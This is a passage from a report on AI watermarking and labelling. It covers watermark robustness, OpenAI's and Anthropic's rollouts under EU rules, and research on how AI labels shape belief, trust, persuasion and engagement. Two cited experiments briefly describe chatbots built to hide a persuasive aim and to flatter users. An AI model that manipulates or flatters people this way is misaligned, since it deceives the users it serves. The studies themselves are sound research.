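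These marks generally don't survive further training well. When someone trains the model on ordinary text, it gradually loses the preferences it learned from the watermarked text. This can happen unintentionally, because many people download open-weight models to train them on their own data. Merging two models or storing the weights with less precision can also weaken a mark. A modest amount of training on unmarked pictures can remove the watermark from an image model's decoder, and a user who has an older, unmarked decoder may be able to swap it in.

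Researchers are developing marks that last through further training. But someone who has the weights, some computing power and a reason to remove the mark still has a great advantage, because they can keep training the model and the developer can't stop them.

### Why OpenAI held back in 2024

Developers that do control their models have also hesitated. By August 2024, OpenAI had a text watermark and a matching detector that had been ready for about a year. The company was divided over whether to release them, according to The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, which drew on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Releasing them seemed responsible but could reduce revenue. In a survey, some ChatGPT users had told OpenAI that they would use ChatGPT less if it included a watermark.

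People often don't do what they say they will in a survey, so some of those users would probably have stayed. But the commercial worry was reasonable, because no law then required a watermark and a student who disliked it could have switched to a competitor without one. Google took that risk the same year by adding its watermark to Gemini, and Nemecek and colleagues note that this attracted far less public attention than Claude's watermark did in 2026.

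OpenAI publicly gave other reasons, including that people could get around the watermark by rewording the text. Google's method has the same weakness, and a watermark that determined cheats can remove may still identify text from everyone else.

Its concern about false accusations was stronger. If teachers checked ten million essays that students had written themselves, a 1% false-positive rate would produce 100,000 false accusations.

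OpenAI also argued that detection would burden non-native speakers more, because they rely more on AI to help them write. Nemecek and colleagues point out that the best-known evidence of bias against these writers comes from ordinary AI detectors, which judge style. A watermark detector uses a key to check for the watermark instead, so that evidence doesn't apply to it. But OpenAI's argument doesn't depend on that evidence. If a Spanish engineer asks ChatGPT to rewrite her English report and her British colleague writes his own, only her report will have the watermark, even if the ideas in both are original.

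#### What OpenAI has done since

OpenAI marked images and audio first, then announced a text watermark called textGrain on 5 October 2026, two months before the EU deadline. Its developer guide leaves unclear whether OpenAI marks text, since it describes marks only for images, PDF files and audio. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests showed that editing can weaken the text watermark.

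OpenAI still has doubts about marking text. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations, and presents the rollout as a response to the AI Act. Researchers get access to the detector first. OpenAI had a working system for about three years before it marked text, and it did so only after a law required marking and, within the EU, covered its competitors too.

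### The reaction to Claude's watermark

In the second week of August 2026, Anthropic said on a support page that Claude would put an imperceptible watermark in its text, but did not say how. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Posts ‘How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content’* (2026) criticised the company for this on 11 August, and Anthropic explained the method three days later. Before then, people had guessed that it used invisible characters or hidden metadata. They had some reason to, since in 2025 users had found invisible Unicode characters in ChatGPT's output, which OpenAI said were a by-product of training.

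Some customers left over the watermark. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) summarises reporting by Business Insider, which counted dozens of posts on X from people who said they had cancelled. Business Insider spoke to four of them, including one who had given up a plan that starts at $100 a month. Within a week, a GitHub tool advertised as removing the watermark had more than 10,000 stars, GitHub's form of endorsement, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

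None of this shows a large loss of customers. Anthropic told Business Insider that cancellations had not increased since the announcement, though it gave no figures. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* points out that people regularly announce on X that they are leaving AI companies, and that some were citing an unrelated news story about the chief executive's wife at the same time. Because OpenAI's survey measured only intentions and these posts show only anger, working out how much a watermark costs a company would require its subscription records.

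#### Which complaints does the evidence support?

Many users objected that the watermark makes Claude's writing and code worse. The tests described earlier found no measurable harm to prose and at most a small loss in code, but they used other models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that two of the experts who led the drafting of the EU Code also rejected the complaint. One of them, Kalina Bontcheva, said that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that this is why the Code has a threshold of 200 tokens. The Code itself mentions a different problem, that detection becomes less reliable in shorter text.

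Such tests can't settle the objection in 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* that AI companies treat words as interchangeable. A careful writer would have a reason to prefer "grey" to "overcast", while Anthropic's example assumes that either will do. But a language model without a watermark also uses a random number to choose between them. The objection therefore applies to how these models write in general, and removing the watermark wouldn't resolve it.

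People also feared that the watermark could identify them. Nobody has published evidence that it does, and the published method encodes no information about the user. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should not process information about a content's creator in order to mark it, so a company that used watermarks to track its customers would be taking a legal risk.

Tracking individual customers also requires longer passages. A company could give each customer a different key, as Nemecek and colleagues note, but it would then have to test a passage against every key. With 1,000 customers and a false-positive rate of 1% per key, an unmarked passage would match about ten keys by chance. To keep the overall rate at 1%, the company would have to set the rate for each key at about 0.001%. If token scores are independent, a passage would then have to be more than three times as long for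 the same chance of detection. The company might be able to trace a long report to a customer, but rarely a short email.

According to published research, light editing usually leaves enough of the watermark's pattern to detect, while paraphrasing with another model or translating the text removes most of it. These findings contradict both the users who claimed that the watermark was trivial to remove and those who claimed that nobody could escape it.

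The best-supported complaint is about authorship. Ubergizmo's *Claude AI faces wave of cancellations over new invisible watermark feature* (2026) describes software engineers who feared that code they had written and Claude had only checked would look like AI work. Anthropic accepts that detecting the watermark doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. The engineers have less to fear than essay writers, because the watermark is so hard to detect in code. Their clients are also unlikely to get access to the detector, whereas universities can apply for it.

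Some of those who cancelled said openly that they did so because they were passing off Claude's work as their own to clients or teachers who expected a person to have done it. They are right that the watermark makes this riskier, but exposing undisclosed AI text is one of its purposes.

### What outsiders can't check

Nemecek and colleagues argue that the August dispute went badly because neither side could prove its case. The researchers' own tests used open models and Google's published code, so the results are evidence about the method but not about Claude. Anthropic could use different settings, and outsiders can't find out whether it does.

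They identified only one assurance that anyone can test on Claude itself, which is that the watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens. People have inspected the text for hidden characters, and so far the results support Anthropic's claim that there are none.

Other claims can be tested only if the company helps. Researchers can't measure the effect on Claude's quality, for example, without unmarked answers to compare. They also can't tell whether Anthropic turns the watermark off for predictable words. The company has written that the watermark "isn't applied" where the text requires an exact output. This could mean that the software switches it off below some threshold of unpredictability, or only that the key has no influence when one word is clearly right. If there is a threshold and it is high, short factual answers could carry almost no watermark.

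Claims about keys are the hardest to check. No experiment on Claude's output could show that Anthropic uses one key for everybody, because text marked with a separate key for each customer would look the same to anyone without the keys.

The researchers propose five remedies:

1. Providers should release matched answers with and without the watermark, and a detector that returns a score instead of only a verdict.
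2. They should publish their settings, including any threshold below which the watermark is off and the share of output this affects.
3. Accredited auditors should examine how companies manage keys, and people should be able to dispute a detection without depending on the company that made it.
4. Everyone should test watermarks in the same way, with separate results for each language and type of content.
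5. Providers should agree on a common way to submit a text to all their detectors.

A company could do the first two by itself at little expense, since it only has to change a setting to generate unmarked answers. The researchers therefore think companies are choosing not to collect the missing evidence.

Nemecek and colleagues give less weight to the risk that public detectors help attackers. An attacker who can see a detector's score can change a few words, check whether the score falls, and repeat until the text passes as unmarked, as Microsoft's researchers have warned. Nemecek and colleagues partly address this by suggesting that only accredited parties should see scores. Their case for publishing the settings is stronger, because people already remove watermarks by paraphrasing, without knowing the settings.

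Regulators also get little attention in the argument. Signatories of the Code must give market surveillance authorities their compliance documents and access to their marking and detection systems on a reasoned request. An authority could therefore ask Anthropic how it assigns keys, although the public might never see the answer because the law protects trade secrets. The Code also sets a February deadline for making watermark detection interoperable, which covers part of the fifth proposal. However, neither the Act nor the Code requires an independent audit, and it is uncertain whether national authorities have the staff to carry one out.

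The companies have met some of these demands. Google published its method, its code and the totals from its test on live users. Anthropic has opened its detector to independent researchers, who can now measure how often it flags human writing that Claude has edited. Anthropic also says that nothing in the watermark or its key would reveal a user, an organisation or a conversation. None of the three companies has released matched answers from the model it serves to users.

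### Keys, detectors and small companies

SynthID-Text uses the same secret key to apply a watermark and to detect it. A company that released a detector for people to run on their own computers would therefore be releasing the key, and anyone who extracted it could forge the watermark in human-written text. Some designs use a public key that can check a watermark but not create one, though the large providers haven't adopted them for text. They run the detector on their own servers instead, which lets them control who uses it.

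This arrangement is awkward for some of the people it is meant to help. A journalist with a leaked memo has to send it to an AI company to find out whether that company's model wrote it. The Code requires signatories to delete the submitted content immediately and use it for nothing else. It also encourages signatories to build detectors that need only a derived version of the content that doesn't reveal its meaning.

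If a watermark key leaks, the company has to switch to a new one and keep the old one in the detector for text already in circulation. Each additional key, like each additional detector, adds another chance of a false match. Cloud partners make the key harder to protect, because any server that applies the watermark needs some form of access to it.

A text detector needs little computation, so most of its cost probably comes from running it as a public service. Signatories have to verify that applicants are journalists or researchers, protect the service against attacks and, on request, supply a signed, time-stamped copy of each result. Image and video detectors run a neural network on each file, so the free access that the Code requires can become expensive, although small providers may charge some heavy users.

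The Code makes some allowances for small companies. They may keep simpler records, and signatories that use an open-source marking tool have to document only what isn't already public. They can also use a supplier's detector or buy a marking service from a specialist.

This help covers most of what the company with the newspaper tool needs. Anthropic supplies the watermark and the detector, and the company has to test its own settings, sign its PDFs and keep the evidence. A competitor that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has to choose a watermark, protect the key, host a detector, vet the people who want to use it and keep it working with older text. The marking rules may therefore push small companies towards the large providers' APIs, even where an open-weight model would be cheaper or would keep their customers' data in-house.

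## Does an AI label change what people believe?

Suppose a social network finds the mark in the travel agency's beach picture and displays "AI-generated" beside it. A viewer might then realise that AI made the picture. She might also doubt that the beach is ever so empty, trust the agency less, or find the place less appealing. People often cite evidence of one of these four effects as proof of another. In experiments, labels nearly always help viewers recognise that AI made the content. They often reduce belief in what the content shows and trust in its source, though usually only slightly, and they seldom make its subject less appealing.

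### Recognising that AI made it

People tend to believe AI labels, including wrong ones. *It Works When It Works*, which covers two online experiments on political images, reports that a label made people see less human involvement in an image whether or not AI had produced it.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with text in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They gave 1,601 Americans a policy message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They told one group that the author was an expert AI model, and 94.6% believed it. They falsely told another group that the author was a human policy expert, and 89.3% believed it. They told a third group nothing about the author, and 39% of that group thought a person had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure.

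If a detector wrongly flags a real photograph and the platform labels it as AI-generated, most people who notice the label will probably believe it, so they are unlikely to catch the mistake.

A general warning about AI is much less useful. In a 2023 experiment, *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, participants watched a series of videos after being told that at least one was a deepfake. Only 21.6% flagged just the deepfake, and nearly half flagged more than one video.

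With chatbots, a label adds little because people already know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a bot, some with a prominent AI label and some without. In every group, 98% or 99% knew afterwards that they had talked to an AI. Almost 30% of the group without a label wrongly remembered seeing one.

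### Judging whether it is true

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, each participant saw 16 headlines, half of them true, in versions written by people or by ChatGPT. An AI label on the ChatGPT versions lowered their perceived accuracy by 3.7% of the rating scale. In the second experiment, the drop was 2%. The drop was about the same for true and false headlines, and for human-written headlines wrongly labeled as AI-generated.

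In the same study, a label that read "False" lowered ratings of perceived accuracy and willingness to share by an average of 9.3 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for the AI label. So the AI label makes people slightly more doubtful, but they don't take "AI-generated" to mean "false".

Those participants were volunteers from an online panel, who may differ from the general public. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, repeated the test on 3,861 British adults from a panel recruited at random from postal addresses. In mid-2024, participants read an article about universal basic income on a page made to look like BBC News. For half, the article ended with a small "AI" icon and a note that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 4.1% of the scale and interest in the policy by 3.2%, but it did not change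 support for the policy. The similar result in a better sample makes a small loss of perceived accuracy for news text fairly credible, at least for 2024.

The loss of belief can be larger for pictures than for headlines. In April 2025, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with genuine news photographs and six with images that AI had made or altered. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened, and an "AI-generated" label lowered that rating by 9.1% of the scale. A larger effect makes sense because a news photo is evidence that the event took place and the label removes that evidence, while a headline's claim may be just as true if a machine wrote it.

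A news site might illustrate a true story with an AI image, and a liar might put a false caption on a real photograph. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested all four combinations of real or AI images with true or false claims. They asked 1,354 people in the EU and the United States whether they believed the claims in 24 posts, six of each kind.

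People correctly rejected false claims next to AI images 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without. But labels also led people to reject more true claims next to AI images and believe more false claims next to human-made ones. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, averaging 0.41 on a measure where 0 means guessing, compared with 0.47 for people who saw no labels. That difference is only just statistically significant. One weakness is that the researchers found too few real posts with an AI image and a true claim, so they rewrote the captions of misleading posts to make them true.

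*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a study with 11,044 participants, reports that labels on AI images lowered belief in political news posts whose claims were true.

Some experiments found no effect on perceived truth. *It Works When It Works* reports no such effect for political images, and Gallegos and colleagues found none for policy messages. Their label named an "expert" AI model, which may have offset some of the doubt an AI label would otherwise cause. A meta-analysis of older studies of automated journalism, cited by Altay and Gilardi, found that people rated computer-written and human-written news as equally credible.

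Lin and Zhang tested AI labels on science posts with 433 people for a 2026 article in the *Journal of Science Communication*. The labels made correct posts less credible and, as The Debrief reported, made false ones more credible. The larger studies of headlines and images don't show this pattern, so the result needs replication before a platform relies on it.

### Why true content loses credibility

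The best-tested explanation is that readers overestimate what the AI did. In their second experiment, Altay and Gilardi gave some participants one of three definitions of "AI-generated" before showing them headlines. In the weak definition, a journalist wrote the article and AI improved its clarity and style. In the medium definition, AI wrote a first draft from the journalist's sources. In the strong definition, AI chose the topic and wrote everything.

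With the weak or medium definition, the label had no significant effect. With the strong definition, it lowered ratings about as much as when participants got no definition. When the label isn't explained, people seem to assume that a machine did the whole job with no human supervision. That assumption would be wrong for a newspaper whose journalists use AI to tidy their prose.

Unfamiliarity with AI may also be part of why the label lowers perceived accuracy. Before showing participants the article, Wang and colleagues gave half of them a short text explaining that generative AI can write like a person and that news media had begun to use it. They expected this explanation to make the label more damaging, but it made the label less damaging. Based on their figures, the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points on a five-point scale without the explanation and about 0.08 with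 it. At the time, 53% of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. If unfamiliarity caused much of the loss, the loss may have shrunk since 2024, but the experiment can't show that.

A third explanation is that people react to the presence of a warning more than to its wording. Pawelczyk and colleagues gave a third of their participants a label that read "Misleading" instead of "AI-generated". The two labels had almost identical effects, 9.3% and 9.1% of the scale. Höltervennhoff and colleagues likewise concluded that participants used the label as a shortcut for deciding whether a claim was true. They did so even in a group where a third of the posts had the wrong label status.

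### Does unlabelled content gain?

If some AI pictures have labels, a viewer might conclude that pictures without labels are real. Researchers first described this "implied truth effect" in fact-checking, where a warning on some false stories made the rest more believable. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the effect persists even when participants get an explanation of the labelling policy.

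The evidence on AI labels is mixed. Pawelczyk and colleagues labelled three of the six AI images shown to each participant in the label groups. Ratings of unlabelled pictures rose by 1.9% of the scale, about a fifth as much as ratings of labelled ones fell. The rise was 2.4% for genuine photographs, which is a benefit, and 1.1% for unlabelled AI images, which was not statistically significant. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which used a much larger sample, also reports that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

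Altay and Gilardi found that labels had no significant effect on unlabelled headlines. Their estimate for the second experiment ranges from a loss of 0.8% of the scale to a gain of 2.2%, so a gain as small as the German one is still possible. *It Works When It Works* also reports an overall effect close to zero on unlabelled AI images. Its analysis suggests that labels made unlabelled images seem more authentic but also made viewers more suspicious in general, and that these effects cancelled out.

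Labelling some pictures as AI-generated seems likely to make people believe unlabelled pictures slightly more, though the size of this effect is uncertain and may depend on how suspicious the labels make people.

#### When partial labelling could mislead

The German figures give a rough idea of when this matters. Suppose a label lowers the perceived authenticity of an AI picture by 9.1 points on a 100-point scale, and every unlabelled AI picture gains 1.9 points. If a platform labels a share L of its AI pictures, the average change is:

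$$\Delta = -9.1\,L + 1.9\,(1-L)$$

This is negative whenever L is above about 17%. The average AI picture would lose 1.7 points at the 33% rate that Indicator measured in 2025, and 4.8 points at the 61% rate in the September 2026 test. So even patchy labelling at these rates makes people more sceptical of AI pictures on average.

But platforms are more likely to miss deceptive AI pictures than harmless ones. A business that uses an ordinary image app usually leaves the mark in place, while someone who wants to deceive has a reason to remove it. Suppose a platform labels 60% of 900 harmless AI pictures and 10% of 100 deceptive ones.

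| AI pictures | Labelled | Unlabelled | Average change in perceived authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 harmless | 540 | 360 | −4.7 points |
| 100 deceptive | 10 | 90 | +0.8 points |

The platform has labelled 55% of its AI pictures, yet the deceptive ones have become slightly more believable and the harmless ones less so. The change for deceptive pictures is almost zero with the smaller gain of 1.1 points that Pawelczyk and colleagues estimated for AI images alone. So in this example the labels do little or nothing against deception, but the evidence that they make it worse is weak. The calculation assumes that the gain stays the same whatever share of pictures has labels, which nobody has tested here.

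AI labels can also help people who spread false claims without using AI. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, labels made false claims next to human-made images more believable. Attaching a false caption to an old photograph is one of the simplest ways to mislead people, and AI marks cannot reveal it.

In the fact-checking research, a "Verified" label on checked stories removed the unearned credibility that unchecked stories had gained. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest trying a similar label for AI, such as "Human-made". Signed camera records could provide evidence for that label, although few photographs have them yet.

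### Trusting whoever used the AI

A reader can accept everything in a report and still think less of its author for using AI. Schilke and Reimann tested this in 13 experiments. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports that they found people who disclosed AI use were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. *LLM or Human?* (2026) adds that organisations were also trusted less, and attributes the loss of trust to lower perceived legitimacy, meaning that people saw the use of AI as less proper. The loss was smaller among people with a favourable view of AI.

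*LLM or Human?* also describes an experiment by Rae in which readers trusted the quality of a text equally whether or not it had an AI label, but when it had one, they considered its creator less qualified and thought less effort had gone into it. Similarly, in a study by Toff and Simon, which Altay and Gilardi discuss, Americans found news articles with an AI label less trustworthy, but no less accurate or fair. The loss of trust was much smaller when the article came with a list of the sources the AI had used.

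*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a paper on news writing, calls this pattern the transparency dilemma. A publisher that discloses its AI use may lose trust to a competitor that uses AI just as much but doesn't disclose it. A labelling law reduces that disadvantage only if the competitor also obeys it.

The loss of trust seems to be limited to the person or organisation that discloses. Altay and Gilardi measured trust in news and journalists before and after participants saw headlines, and found no difference between those who saw labels and those who didn't. Wang and colleagues found no increase in general concern about misinformation. These results give little support to the fear that a few AI labels will make people distrust all media, though both experiments measured only a single short exposure.

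A label's effect may also depend on what people believe about the surrounding content. In an older experiment described in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Jakesch and colleagues showed people profiles of Airbnb hosts, all written by humans. Telling participants that AI had written the profiles lowered trust only if they thought they were seeing a mixture of AI and human writing. Social media feeds also mix the two.

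### Being persuaded

Most persuasion experiments measure people's views before and after they read a message. Gallegos and colleagues chose four little-debated policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, because opinions on such topics are easier to change. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

The label made almost no difference. Readers who saw the AI label were 0.11 points more supportive than those who saw no label, with a margin of error of nearly two points either way. The experiment could therefore have missed a reduction of up to about a fifth of the persuasive effect, but the label did not remove most of it. Older participants reacted somewhat less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

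This seems to conflict with earlier research. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments with an AI label less persuasive than the same arguments with a human label. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of political messages do not reliably predict whether the messages change their minds.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested conversations instead of fixed messages. In the last week of July 2026, their participants talked to a chatbot instructed to argue for one of 60 policies and to hide its persuasive aim. The label followed the design of the EU icon. Participants saw it on a card before the chat and on a banner throughout, and 97.8% remembered it. The chatbot shifted opinions by 13.1 points with the label and 12.6 without it. The researchers had decided in advance to treat the two effects as equivalent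 if they differed by less than 3.7 points, and the result passed that test.

A third group saw the same label and also the bot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its methods and the order to conceal its goal. That group's views shifted by only 6.3 points. These participants also thought worse of the campaign behind the bot, an effect the plain AI label didn't have. The experiment can't show which part of the extra information made the difference. But the result suggests that viewers who want to guard against influence need to know a message's purpose, which no provenance mark contains.

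*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested 2,610 people with a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters and agrees with its users. A basic AI disclosure did not change their opinions of the bot. An explicit warning about sycophancy slightly lowered their trust in it but barely reduced the influence of its advice.

#### Deepfakes that viewers know are fake

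Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether a fabricated confession would still influence viewers who had been told it was fake. They ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, participants watched a fictional official admit to taking a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video was a deepfake, and some in the second experiment read only a general warning that deepfakes exist. In a control version of the official's video, background noise drowned out the confession.

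The table shows the share of participants who thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| What participants saw | Official (second experiment) | Influencer (third experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning | 62.5% | Not tested |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Real video, no warning | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Real video, wrongly called a deepfake | 65.8% | 78.9% |
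| Control video with the confession drowned out | 10.4% | Not tested |

The specific warning had a large effect, but about half of those who read it still relied on the video. Some of them may not have believed the warning, but even among participants who agreed that the video was fake, 45% to 54%, depending on the experiment, still used it to conclude that the person was guilty.

The fictional setting is the main reason for caution. Participants judged an invented man by a fake video inside an invented story, and some may have treated his confession as part of the plot. The researchers acknowledge this problem and compare it to watching a film, where viewers don't consider a character innocent just because the story is made up. The groups were also small, most with 34 to 60 people.

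A larger follow-up reduces the second problem. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) gave 1,250 British participants a written account of a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake witness accuse a local politician, while a control group saw no video. A warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake greatly reduced belief in his guilt, but people who read it still thought him guiltier than the control group did. The accusation came from a third person, so participants could more easily set it aside. However, the warning described the content only as "likely to be false", which left room for doubt.

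Both warnings were more forceful than a typical platform label. They filled the screen before the video and explained what a deepfake is. A small "AI-generated" tag under a clip would probably have less effect.

### Wording, placement and the EU's icons

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compares label wordings in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with a misleading AI image. In the first experiment, "AI-Generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect. "False" lowered it by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. In the second experiment, a label stating that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. Because every image was misleading, the experiments can't show how much the stronger wording would reduce belief in honest posts.

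A watermark can show that AI made a picture, which is enough to label it "AI-generated", but someone has to check the facts before a platform can label it "False" or "Misleading". Altay and Gilardi recommend labelling false AI content as false, instead of relying on viewers to infer that from an AI label.

More detailed labels may help honest users of AI. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) compared basic, moderate and detailed labels on AI images. Participants found the detailed labels clearer and more trustworthy, and the added detail did not reduce engagement. This agrees with the finding that readers stop penalising a headline when they learn that AI only polished it. A platform that has kept the record of edits in a Content Credential could use it to produce a label such as "AI removed an object from the background".

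According to Freshfields, the EU's user tests measured whether people notice and understand an icon, and icons with an explicit word did best. That result isn't evidence that such icons make people judge content more accurately. In the chatbot experiment, nearly everyone noticed a label based on the EU design, but it didn't make them harder to persuade.

The Code's placement rules are also meant to make labels easy to recognise. Signatories that label deep fakes must make the icon recognisable at once, without a click, and keep it visible long enough to be recognised. The icon normally has to be part of the content itself, and audio with no visual display needs a spoken or other audible notice. Platforms' own labels don't have to meet these rules, and some appear only in a post's description.

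Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite interviews in which visually impaired people struggled to use the visual cues that identify AI content, often because the cues were poorly or inconsistently designed. The final Code's design requirements include accessibility.

### From surveys to real feeds

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid participants to look at a few posts and answer a question about each. Asking whether an event happened makes people think about accuracy, which they may not do while scrolling. Participants also had little other information to judge by. Pawelczyk and colleagues blurred the account names and left out likes and comments, and Altay and Gilardi showed headlines without a source. On a real platform, someone may believe a post because a friend shared it, regardless of its label.

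For these reasons, a label's direct effect is probably smaller in a real feed. If only half of viewers noticed the label, and it affected them as it did the German participants, the average loss in perceived authenticity would be about 4.6 points instead of 9.1.

Over time, people may get used to labels and ignore them. Or, after years of seeing them, they may assume that any picture without one is real, a habit that an experiment with 12 posts can't detect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that their chatbot result doesn't settle what labels do in feeds, where users may not otherwise know who or what produced a post.

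The samples also limit the conclusions. The German participants were 31 on average, and most had a university degree. Much of the evidence on headlines and wording dates from 2023 and 2024, before many people had much experience with generative AI. Wang and colleagues used the most representative sample but tested only one article on one policy.

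## Does an AI label change what people do?

People who tell a researcher they would scroll past an AI picture may still stop to look at it on their phones. To measure how labels change behaviour, researchers need records of what people clicked, liked or bought, and companies hold most of those records. Field evidence is therefore much scarcer than survey evidence, and the results often differ.

Surveys of intended behaviour have found effects in opposite directions. At Copenhagen Business School, Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer showed almost 700 people identical posts labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports that the "AI-generated" label lowered emotional engagement by about 46 percentage points for emotional posts, such as an influencer's sunset post, and 27 points for informative ones. Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI*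 describes a Chinese experiment in which 479 people looked at a screenshot of a TikTok product video. Those who saw an AI notice thought less of the video's quality but were more willing to engage with it.

### Likes and plays on live platforms

The best evidence on likes comes from TikTok, and the effect there is far smaller than the Copenhagen one. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compares audience responses before and after TikTok required creators to disclose AI-generated content. The paper's later version covers 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts. Disclosed posts received 7% to 8% fewer likes and 7% less engagement overall, according to *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, a summary for marketers by Science Says.

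Carney and colleagues also ran eight preregistered experiments to find out why, and ruled out concerns about quality and a general dislike of AI. They attribute the penalty to followers' one-sided bond with a creator, which weakens when followers think the creator made little effort. The penalty disappeared when the AI tool seemed to require skill, as with Photoshop's neural filters. So a label that specified the tool or the work involved might hurt an honest creator less than a bare "AI-generated" label.

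A before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the label's effect from other changes on TikTok at the time. Some creators may have stopped posting AI content when the rule arrived, and those who disclosed may have made a different kind of video. The study covered creators' accounts, so the 7% may not apply to a public health agency or a news site, where followers have less of a personal bond to lose.

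Li, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement*, used a stronger design to study another large video platform. They compared categories with many AI videos to categories with few, before and after a disclosure policy, so that changes affecting the whole platform would cancel out. Plays and likes of AI videos generally fell after the policy. But labeled AI videos got more engagement than unlabeled ones, whether the creator or the platform added the label.

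Li and colleagues suggest that open disclosure relieves viewers' distrust. They call their findings preliminary, and there are other explanations. Creators who follow the rules may be more established and make better videos. The platform may also check popular videos first, in which case popularity would lead to the label.

Ranking could produce the same pattern. Yicai Global's *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash* reported that the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu had announced it would restrict the distribution of AI posts without clear disclosure. The announcement followed complaints about videos made with Seedance 2.0, a generator from TikTok's parent company ByteDance. On a platform with that policy, labelled AI posts would outperform unlabelled ones even if no viewer noticed the labels. YouTube promises in *Disclosing use of GenAI content*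 that disclosure won't limit a video's audience or its eligibility to earn money. But labelled videos may reach fewer people if viewers respond less to them and the recommendation system favours videos that get a response.

A randomised trial would avoid most of these problems because it would assign labels to posts at random. *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags* registers such a trial on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, for 31 March to 30 April 2026. The researchers planned to measure clicks, likes, comments and saved posts using the platform's own data. The registration is only a plan, but it shows that a platform can run this test in a month.

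There is even less evidence for Europe. Uuk reported in August that Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge had pointed to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know AI made the content. But the TikTok data and the study by Li and colleagues both predate the EU's transparency rules. Four months of labelled European feeds should now be enough for a first comparison, if the platforms share their data.

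Sharing matters more than likes for misinformation, and the evidence on sharing is still about intentions. In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments on label wording, a label that only identified the content as AI-generated had little effect on people's intentions to engage with misleading posts. *Unspectacular Feed* reports that labels warning of potential harm were better suited to discouraging people from sharing.

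### Who opens the label?

Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports the number of views and actions for "AI info" labels from 1 to 29 October 2024, about five months after the company began labelling AI content more widely. A view is one appearance of a label on a screen, and an action is one interaction with it, such as tapping to learn more.

| App | Label views | Label actions | Actions per view |
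|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Over 380 billion | Over 26 million | About 1 in 15,000 |
| Instagram | Over 1 trillion | Over 60 million | About 1 in 17,000 |
| Threads | Over 150 million | Over 480,000 | About 1 in 300 |

The median view count in the September 2026 audit of deep fakes and AI content was 160,000. At Instagram's rate, a labelled deep fake with that many views would get about ten taps.

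Sørensen reports that Michael Wessel, one of the Copenhagen researchers, interprets Meta's data as showing that only about 0.006% of users engaged with the labels. But the figure is a share of label views, and one person can see hundreds of labels in a month. If Instagram's trillion label views came from two billion people, each would have seen 500 labels on average, and up to 3% of them could have tapped at least once, which is still a very small share.

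A person may also read "AI info" and decide that she has learned enough without tapping it. Meta counts a view whenever the label appears, whether or not anyone looks at it, so its figures combine viewers who overlooked the label with viewers who understood it and moved on. Wessel thinks many platforms deliberately make labels easy to overlook, because clear labels would reduce engagement.

Going by these counts, hardly anyone will open a Content Credential to read the details in its signed metadata. A platform that wants viewers to know, for example, that AI only removed a tree has to put that on the visible label.

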